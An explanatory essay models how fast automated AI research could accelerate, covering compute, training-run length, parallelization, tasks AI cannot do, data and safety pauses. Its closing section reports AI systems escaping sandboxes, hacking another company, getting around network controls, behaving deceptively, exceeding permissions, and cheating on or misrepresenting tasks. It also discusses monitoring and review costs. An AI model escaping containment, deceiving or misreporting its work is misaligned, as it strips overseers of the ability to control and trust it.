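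*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of experiments. In that model, halving the growth of compute roughly halves growth in the length of tasks AI can do, or cuts it by 45% if human researchers also contribute. The model doesn't include AIs that do research and become more numerous as software improves, so it applies better to the years before full automation.

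Such a slowdown may come soon. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI estimates that they held 15 to 20% between them at the end of 2025. If they kept growing a third faster than the world's supply, they would use about 80% of it within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the supply. If that rate were 2.6-fold a year, they would make about 1.7 years' worth of progress a year instead of 2.4 in the case with σ = 1 and equal weights.

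## How short can each round of improvement become?

Even with plenty of chips, each round of improvement would take time, because a company has to find an improvement, build it into a new AI system and test that system before using it for research. Training alone takes three months or more for the largest models. With only four rounds a year, software would have to improve about 5.5-fold in each round to fit three years of progress into one. If each round improved software only twofold, rounds could last no more than about 37 days to achieve the same progress.

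### What continuous equations leave out

In the standard equation, every gain in software immediately adds to research effort, which immediately produces further gains. Ord argues that this leaves out the generation time, which is how long each trip round the loop takes. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short for most people to notice, but in AI research each one may last for months.

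The most extreme kinds of growth look very different when improvement comes in separate rounds rather than continuously. Suppose A measures an AI system's ability and each round adds A² to it. Starting from 2, ability rises to 6, then 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. A grows very fast but is still finite after any number of rounds. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after half a unit of time, which is halfway through the first round if a round lasts one unit.

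Ord's theorem gives the exact condition for infinite growth in a loop made of steps. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the gain it brings. Then A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

Σ T_n < ∞ and Σ ΔA_n = ∞.

For A to pass every finite level by some date, the lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, and the gains must add up to more than any finite number. If only finitely many rounds fit in before a date, and each adds a finite amount, A is finite on that date. If infinitely many rounds fit in but their gains have a finite total, A never rises above that total. If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before the total time of the rounds is up.

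Meeting one condition easily doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, all the rounds together take about 100 years, and A reaches infinity by then even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

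The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. In his example, AI takes over the research that keeps doubling the speed of computer chips. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run on chips twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double each time. Infinitely many generations of chips still fit into a finite time if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

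Ord calls the example instructive but impractical, not least because chipmakers can't put a new generation into production in an afternoon. He thinks it highly unlikely that any loop in AI research could become arbitrarily short, so he expects growth to accelerate for a while without heading for infinity. This pattern is rare in continuous equations but normal when growth comes in steps.

The theorem does little to rule out dramatic progress, which takes ten doublings rather than infinitely many. The practical questions are how short the rounds can get and how much software will have improved by the time they get that short.

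### What a floor does

Ord considers a minimum length for each round a particularly likely way for acceleration to end. If every round improves software by the same percentage, growth speeds up only as long as the rounds keep getting shorter. In his account, research starts at human speed (phase 0), the rounds then shrink (phase 1), growth becomes steady at machine speed once they reach their minimum length (phase 2), and progress levels off near the ceiling (phase 3).

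Suppose software doubles in each round, the first round takes 90 days, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. With no floor on round length, infinitely many rounds would fit into 900 days. The table shows the effect of different floors if the ceiling is 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the start, which takes 20 doublings to reach.

| Shortest possible round | When rounds get that short | Software gain by then | Growth at that pace | When software reaches the ceiling |
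|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | From the start | None | 1.2 OOMs a year | Day 1,800 |
| 30 days | After about 10 rounds (day 600) | 3 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs a year | About day 890 |
| 10 days | After about 21 rounds (day 800) | 6.3 OOMs | 11 OOMs a year | About day 790 |
| No floor | Never | | No limit | About day 790 |

With a 30-day floor, acceleration ends when software is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. Phase 2 is still fast enough to count as dramatic progress, and it covers the remaining 3 orders of magnitude in less than ten months. A 10-day floor makes no difference, because software reaches the ceiling before rounds become that short. Lowering the floor from 90 days to 30 saves two and a half years, but lowering it further to 10 saves only about 100 days. Progress in the first year isn't dramatic in any of the four cases, because even without a floor software doubles fewer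 than five times.

The 10% figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how quickly rounds would shrink. The assumption that each round brings the same percentage gain may also be wrong. If r is above 1, a larger AI workforce should achieve more in each round, even if the rounds never get shorter.

Fixing every round at 90 days nearly doubles the time software takes to improve by 6 OOMs, but it doesn't prevent a dramatic year if r stays at 1.2 throughout. This result comes from the standard equation with λ at 1, modified so that the number of AI researchers rises only when a round ends. If the first round doubles software, the fourth improves it 2.5-fold and the eighth 4.3-fold. The first four rounds together bring a 24-fold gain, the next four about 130-fold, and the four after that about 4,700-fold. Software passes 6 OOMs after about 990 days, compared with about 520 in the continuous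 equation.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a general speed limit for loops with a fixed delay. He defines a reproduction number R, which compares how strongly AI progress boosts further research with how quickly research gets harder. In the standard equation, R is the same as r. If R is above 1, a small lead in capability (measured in OOMs) grows over time, but its growth rate can't exceed

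ln(R)/τ,

where τ is the delay, however much research the company does. With R at 1.2 and a delay of half a year, such a lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. With a delay of 0.3 years, which Burtsev uses for secretive companies with quick internal cycles, it takes 1.1 years. He chose both delays as plausible values and didn't measure either.

The formula limits how fast gains can compound from round to round, but the gain in a single round can still be enormous. In Burtsev's most explosive scenario, AI goes from broad competence to superintelligence in 0.45 years, which is less than one half-year cycle. That scenario assumes a very strong feedback effect, for which he has no direct evidence.

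### Why training runs take months

Training the next model appears to be the longest wait in the loop today, and it has been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Companies lengthened training runs to put more compute into each model, and this provided about a third of the increase in compute since 2018.

A training run can be too long, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and may overtake it, as Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *The longest training run*. A run that lasts T years and has to finish on a given date gets an amount of computation proportional to T. But it starts with technology only e^(−gT) times as good as what is available on the finish date, where g is the combined growth rate of hardware and software. The best length is therefore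 T = 1/g, which maximizes the product T·e^(−gT).

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold a year for the same price. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. The 2022 estimate was 14 to 15 months. On recent trends, the largest runs would reach 8.6 months around 2027.

The same formula suggests that an explosion would push companies towards shorter runs. If chips stay the same but software improves 1,000-fold a year, the best length is 1/ln 1,000 years, or 53 days. If ten years' progress happened in one year, it would be 16 days. These numbers are only a rough guide, because they assume that progress is smooth and that a company can't add new algorithms to a run that has already started. Still, the three-month length is evidently partly a choice that makes sense at the present pace, rather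 than a fixed feature of AI research.

Shorter runs use less training compute, because the same chips do less work in less time. Cutting a run from 90 days to 30 reduces training compute by a factor of three, or about 0.5 OOMs, and cutting it to 10 days reduces it by nearly one OOM. In the worked example, if training takes up all of each round, doubling efficiency while cutting the time by 10% multiplies effective training compute by 1.8 instead of 2. After ten rounds, the total gain is about 360-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, the loss stops growing, and each later doubling in efficiency doubles effective training compute.

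A company can also shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips. But if its stock of chips is fixed, it has to take them from experiments or from running the AI researchers, and the more chips share a run, the more data they have to exchange.

Forethought considered a loop in which AI keeps making its own training faster, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. Ord accepts the logic but expects training time to reach a minimum that further improvements can't lower. Well before that point, a company that halves the computation needed to train a model can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

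### Skipping the long run

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could get around this by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, instead of training a new one from scratch. They add that it is unclear how much improvement this could produce, and that there is no direct evidence on to what extent slow processes would hold back the loop.

Post-training cycles are probably shorter than full training runs, but it is hard to say by how much. Ord proposes that leading companies report their generation times for both the main training run and later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

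Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI system redesigning its own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work. Ord reckons that a better way of doing the main training run takes months to design, and that a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades. But the shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Ord expects gains from a better scaffold to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

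Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why progress on one part can stall. Suppose that a system needs two processes and that their costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Here A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is the efficiency of the whole. If the two start equal and AI improves only the second, the whole can never become more than twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, it can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs. This could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the other parts become the bottleneck.

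If training takes 60 days of a 90-day round, and choosing, combining and testing improvements take the other 30, even instant training would leave a 30-day round. To get down to 10 days, the company would also have to do that other work three times as fast.

### Work that more researchers can't speed up

The economist Phil Trammell doubts that a company could always shorten those other steps by putting millions of AI researchers on them (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). He argues that twice as many factories can produce twice as many of the same goods, but a second research team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if the work can be split into different tasks and the results combined.

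The standard equation partly allows for this, since a λ below 1 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. But λ is the same however many researchers there are, so the equation implies that enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds that implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

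He therefore adds another quantity he calls parallelization technology, which is whatever allows more researchers to work usefully at the same time. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

Trammell sees two reasons why AI research has such a limit. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. AIs should find this easier than people do, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without any training. Trammell expects a large but finite one-time increase in how many researchers a company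 can use.

Whether an explosion occurs then depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, nothing changes. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still occurs but is slower. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

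A simplified version of this fits into the standard equation. Suppose that the number of usable researchers, P, is the scarcer quantity from the start and grows as P = A^φ. Putting P in place of E gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β+φλ).

Progress accelerates if φλ is greater than β, which means φ must be above 1/r. If r is 1.2, φ must be above 0.83, so each doubling of software must raise the number of usable researchers by more than 78%. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the increase must be more than 44%. The table uses an r of 1.2, a λ of 1 and a first doubling that takes one month.

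| Increase in usable researchers per doubling of software | φ | Long-run pace | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Slows down | About 34 years |
| 41% | 0.5 | Slows down | 35 months |
| 78% | 0.83 | Stays the same | 10 months |
| 87% | 0.9 | Accelerates | 8 months |
| 100% | 1 | Accelerates | 6 months |

Dramatic progress comes within a year in all of the last three rows, so Trammell's distinction between an explosion and steady exponential growth is hardly visible there. A limit that rises much more slowly than software improves would prevent such rapid progress. As the top row shows, a large jump at the start would not overcome that limit by itself unless it made the first doubling take far less than a month.

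There is almost no evidence on which row is right. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so historical data contain little information about a limit that rarely applied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The experimenters could then see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work, and how far that point moves with better coordination tools. The history of such a problem might also help, because improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, while those that build on each other probably had to come in order.

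However, coordination may be a temporary problem. If AIs doing research could share their internal states directly instead of putting them into words, a very large group might work almost like a single mind. The main limit would then be the sequential steps in experiments. Trammell mentions faster chips as a way to shorten these steps. That doesn't help when the chips are fixed, but software can sometimes shorten them too. For example, transformers can process all the words in a training text at once, while older language models had to process them one after another.

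Another objection is that AI progress doesn't have to come from adding more AI researchers. Trammell agrees that individual AI researchers could become more intelligent, and that companies could make them more varied in how they think. At present, copies of a model tend to share biases, and he remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and presents his model as a reason to doubt forecasts of when it will happen.

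A company that couldn't use more researchers could also run fewer of them at higher speed. They would plan experiments and discuss results faster, but their training runs would take just as long.

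## Would missing data or tasks that AI cannot do slow the loop?

The standard equation assumes that AI can do every task in AI research. If people still have to do a few of them, those tasks could limit the speed of the whole loop, however fast AI does the rest. If recent trends continue, AI would probably take over tasks quickly enough to avoid this limit. But those trends come from tasks that a computer can score, and AI may learn other tasks much more slowly.

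### The weakest-link effect

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, in steps that must follow one another. AI takes over 90 hours of the work and people keep the other 10. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 hours. If it works 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 hours. Even if AI needs no time at all, the human part still takes 10 hours, so automating 90% of the work speeds up the project at most tenfold. In general, when AI does a share a of the work at s times human speed, the project goes

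1/(1 − a + a/s)

times as fast, which is always less than 1/(1−a).

A tenfold speed-up looks like enough for dramatic progress, which requires software to improve only six or seven times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024. But a constant tenfold speed-up produces smaller gains over time as ideas get harder to find. With r at 1.2, λ at 1 and software tripling every year beforehand, software would improve about 16-fold in the first year. A 1,000-fold gain in that year would take a constant speed-up of about 340-fold, with AI doing 99.7% of the work. With λ at 0.6, it would take about 56-fold, with AI doing 98%.

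Research is rarely as rigid as this. A company can often make up for a scarce kind of work with more of a plentiful kind, for instance by having AI try fifty versions of an experiment instead of asking a senior researcher which one to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can measure this too, although here it applies to different research tasks rather than to labour and compute. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI works out the resulting limit in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, AI labour is unlimited and all the human researchers move to the remaining tasks, research output can rise to at most

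(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.5 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 6× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | about 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | about 130,000× |

When σ is 0, tasks can't replace each other, and the limit is the same as for the project with steps in sequence. The largest numbers show how much the limit depends on σ, but they aren't forecasts, because they assume unlimited AI labour, which never exists in practice. Nobody has measured σ for tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's model of how AI might automate the economy.

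### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

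With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, progress keeps accelerating only if

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. The returns for efficiency are λη/β, which equals r if software improves only by becoming more efficient. The returns for capability are λμ/((1−σ)β), the number of times the limit in the table doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

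Fast progress in efficiency can't make up for slow progress in capability, or the reverse. If only efficiency improves, more and more AI researchers wait for the same people to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

In this model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. If the returns for efficiency are 1.2 and λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to cut that share by more than 44% when σ is 0, or more than 20% when σ is 0.61.

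### What recent trends imply

Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by comparing two growth rates. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The estimate with the most weight, 3.2-fold a year, is based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. By itself, it would give returns of 1.36. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, and would give about 0.1.

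Capability is harder to estimate because there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli starts from the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI completes half the time, and METR measures it mostly on software tasks. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he infers that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Together with a σ of 0.61, this gives returns of 3.45.

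He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 (an explosion) | | | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support one. The simulations are more useful for comparing the obstacles. Slow efficiency progress is the only obstacle that prevents an explosion in 37% of them, while tasks that AI can't do are the only obstacle in 7%. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency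 progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The estimate for capability is well above 1, but it is uncertain. The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks over one hour, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work, which would reduce the returns to about 1.4. Keeping the 60% figure but setting σ to 0 has almost the same effect. If both changes are right, the returns are about 0.5, and the tasks left to humans would stop the loop from accelerating.

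METR's tasks also differ from much real research because they have a clear scope, need little outside context and are scored automatically. Tadepalli assumes that length alone determines whether AI can do a task, so a five-minute decision about which project to drop counts as easy. If the time horizon on messier work doubled only about every 15 months, the returns for capability would fall to 1 even with his other main assumptions unchanged.

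The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also leaves out some things that could make an explosion easier. AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also doesn't cover full automation, after which no human tasks would remain to slow the loop.

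### Can automation outrun the remaining tasks?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model of the wider economy. In their model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Hard-to-automate tasks don't change this result, provided that AI takes over tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

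That simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it can't show how long the last human tasks in that research would resist automation. Six years is also slow compared with the one-year explosions considered here. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would constrain progress.

If AI doesn't take over more tasks, getting better at the ones it already does brings smaller and smaller gains. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) offers a way to calculate these gains for any field, from cancer drugs to software. They depend on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold progress back. In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. If machines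 take 40% of the budget, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by 0.4%.

As the machines improve, the laboratory needs to spend a smaller share of its budget on them and can spend more on the people who do everything else. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5.

| Work per dollar, AI compared with people | Machines' share of the budget | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90% | 1× |
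| 100 times as much | 47% | 28× |
| 10,000 times as much | 8% | 84× |
| No limit | 0% | 100× |

In the third row, making AI another 10% more productive would speed up research by less than 1%. This is the same weakest-link effect expressed in terms of the budget, and it gives the same limit of 100.

The values in Jones's formula vary widely between fields. Someone designing a cancer drug has to identify a mutation, understand the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI can already predict protein structures, but it can't finish a clinical trial overnight. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts drugs and chips, which people have to test physically, with software, where almost every stage is digital. AI can therefore repeat the whole software development cycle thousands of times without building or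 testing anything physical. The tests still need chips to run on, however, and the largest take months.

### Running out of text

AI can't take over a task without some way to learn it. Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace of AI progress after 2028. Experts can write examples for AI to imitate, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system already better than they are.

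A shortage of text would probably be a milder problem in a software explosion than in the ordinary growth of AI. Companies have needed more text largely because they trained larger models on more chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a training run of a given length can't process much more text than before unless the model gets smaller or sparser. But if better data has driven much of the past progress in software, as Epoch AI suspects, AI researchers would still need a way to keep improving the data.

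The main alternative to training on human text is to have a model attempt a problem many times, check each answer automatically, and train the model on whether it succeeded. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run tests on a program, within seconds, and recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied heavily on this feedback. In biology, checking an answer may require an experiment that is slow, expensive and hard to interpret. A company could simulate some experiments, but the model would then learn any mistakes in the simulation.

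Skills learned on one task may carry over to others. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that AI eventually automates every task if data from each task helps automate every other task, directly or through a limited number of intermediate tasks. This holds even if some tasks benefit far more from data than others. If data from one task doesn't help automate any other, automation in the paper's model can stop partway when tasks are good substitutes for each other. The proof concerns the very long run, so the last tasks could still take longer to automate than a software explosion lasts.

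Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower way to overcome a data shortage, in which higher economic output pays for more data collection. This could help a company that needs thousands of recordings of a surgeon at work, but selling AI services, hiring people and making the recordings would take time.

### Skills that nobody can score

Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make AI good at everything. Current methods work best where a computer can rate the output, and he thinks performance may level off where it can't. Training data also lack much of what people know but can't easily put into words, as well as the context they pick up at work. A very intelligent system could therefore still lack particular skills because nobody had a way to train them.

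His argument also applies to time horizons. A system that never failed at tasks like METR's would have an infinite time horizon, but it might not be creative or able to learn from a few examples. In Tadepalli's model, that system would have automated all of AI research.

The loop could run without skills such as negotiating or running a hospital if AI research didn't need them. Suppose AI researchers made training 1,000 times more efficient, and the new systems became much better at mathematics and programming but only slightly better at those other skills. The increase in effective compute would count as dramatic progress, but the rest of the world would change less than one might expect from a 1,000-fold gain.

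### Does AI research have this problem?

Much of AI research is easy to score. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text, how fast a program runs and how many test problems a system solves. Chan and colleagues argue that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems and find the ones that speed up their own progress. This makes AI research much better suited to automatic feedback than biology.

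Choosing what to work on is harder to score, because a company may not know for a year whether a new direction was worth pursuing. But a company that runs thousands of experiments also collects thousands of examples of ideas that worked or failed, which it can use to train AI to predict which new ideas will work. Chan and colleagues give some evidence that this is possible, citing cases in which AI predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking.

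These predictions probably work best for ideas that resemble past ones and that a small experiment can test. Changes as large as the transformer happen only a few times in a decade, so AI has very few examples to learn from. If a software explosion needed several such changes, judging them could remain a bottleneck long after AI had taken over the everyday work. The shortage of examples would matter much less if a long series of smaller improvements were enough.

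Even when a task is easy to score, AI may not be able to do it. People can usually check whether a bug has been fixed, but Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so a good score may not mean a good result. If people had to check results before the next step could begin, and checking took 1% of the time that the research used to take, the research could become at most 100 times as fast.

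## Would human decisions slow the loop?

People could slow the loop at any point by deciding to wait, but the main models leave this out. The standard equation has no term for such delays, and the four frictions that Chan and colleagues name don't include them. Ord mentions monthly speed limits, enforced pauses and bans as possible responses to the risks, then sets them aside to study how the loop behaves. In effect, the models assume that a company starts using each improved AI system immediately, without waiting for a safety check, for legal approval or for its staff to understand what has changed.

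AI companies stopped training several times in 2026, for between 11 days and several weeks. A single pause of that length would hardly affect a year of dramatic progress, but the same delay in every round of the loop could prevent that progress.

### What a fixed delay does to a fast loop

Suppose a company has to review each new system for 30 days before using it, and all research stops during the review. The review makes a 90-day round a third longer but triples the length of a 15-day round. The table assumes software doubles in each round.

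| Round without review | Round with review | Gain in a year without review | Gain in a year with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 120 days | 17-fold | 8-fold |
| 30 days | 60 days | about 4,600-fold | about 70-fold |
| 15 days | 45 days | about 20 million-fold | about 280-fold |

In the last two rows, the review reduces progress to below 1,000-fold, the threshold for a dramatic year. Like the technical limits, it sets a minimum length for each round, so no more than 12 doublings can fit into a year however fast the research becomes. The ten doublings needed to reach the threshold could still fit, but only if the rest of each round took less than a week.

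A company could reduce the delay from reviews in two ways. If the rule requires one review per system, the company could improve its software more in each round and so need fewer reviews. With three 120-day rounds, each would have to bring a tenfold gain to reach 1,000-fold in a year. The company could also keep its existing AI researchers working during the review, so that only the extra help from the new system is delayed.

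A single pause slows the loop much less, because research then resumes where it stopped. In the earlier example, where r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves 1,000-fold in about six months. A 30-day pause would extend that to about seven months.

Some safety measures use up compute instead of time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. With that overhead, a fixed set of chips could run about a sixth fewer AI researchers. If λ is 1, each doubling would take 20% longer, whether doublings took months or days. The overhead wouldn't change r, so a loop that was going to accelerate would still do so.

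### Release and internal use

The loop runs inside the company, and companies use their new systems internally before releasing them, so delaying public release doesn't directly slow the loop. A delay might speed the loop up a little at first, because the company could use chips that would otherwise have served customers. Over time, though, the lost revenue would mean the company could buy fewer chips.

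OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's development and release, with a safety review before each move to the next. Researchers first train and test the model in an isolated environment, then employees use it for practical work, and finally customers get it. Delaying the last stage keeps the model from customers while employees can keep using it, so to slow the loop, people have to stop the training or keep the model out of the company's own research.

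Governments have little control over how companies use AI for internal research. Chan and colleagues argue that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what companies must measure.

### What companies and the US government stopped in 2026

OpenAI's best-known delay of the year was to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October but shelved in September. The model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its permissions, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company set a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. It is unclear from press reports whether OpenAI's own researchers kept using the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so work on new models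 evidently continued.

Other decisions that year did affect research. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environments during a cybersecurity test and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest run until 28 August and some smaller experimental ones for longer, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

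On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around its network controls and reached a public chatbot. The model wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped again, halting training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training and evaluation stopped for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

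These stops slowed the loop only slightly. OpenAI's stops of two weeks and 11 days total 25 days, and it continued some smaller-scale training while its largest run was on hold. Even if all research had stopped for 25 days, a company could still complete ten doublings in the rest of the year by finishing one every 34 days instead of every 36 or 37.

The September incident also suggests how quickly people react. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. In that time, AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as people would do about 75 hours of a person's work. OpenAI now has a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, so the slow part is now deciding to stop.

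The clearest case of a delay to internal use came in July, when OpenAI withdrew staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI later restored limited access. It has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, as it explained when it released GPT-6 Astra. Such a check matters more to the loop than any wait before release.

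The US government's main intervention was a Commerce Department order on 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling its two newest models for all users, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

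For 18 days the order kept some of Anthropic's staff from using its best models. It isn't clear whether employees who were US citizens continued to use them for research. The licence requirement concerned access to existing models, not the training of new ones.

An executive order issued shortly before this invited companies to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before public release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, but the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic amounted to this. A company can still use the model for its own research during the 30 days, so the wait would have the effect shown in the table only if it also applied to internal use. CEPA, another think tank, notes that OpenAI limited the release of its most advanced model because of the White House's concerns about cybersecurity, but this doesn't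 show that OpenAI stopped using the model internally.

### Proposals to pace automated research

Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. Effective compute would have to grow 78% a month to increase 1,000-fold in a year, but it grew only about 21% a month from 2020 to 2024. A monthly limit between those rates would prevent growth that dramatic and still allow faster progress than in 2020 to 2024.

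The gain is hard to measure because effective compute has to be estimated, and published estimates of software progress differ widely. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But a model could become much better at research without a matching change in any one score, and a company close to the limit would have a reason to prefer the measure that showed the least progress.

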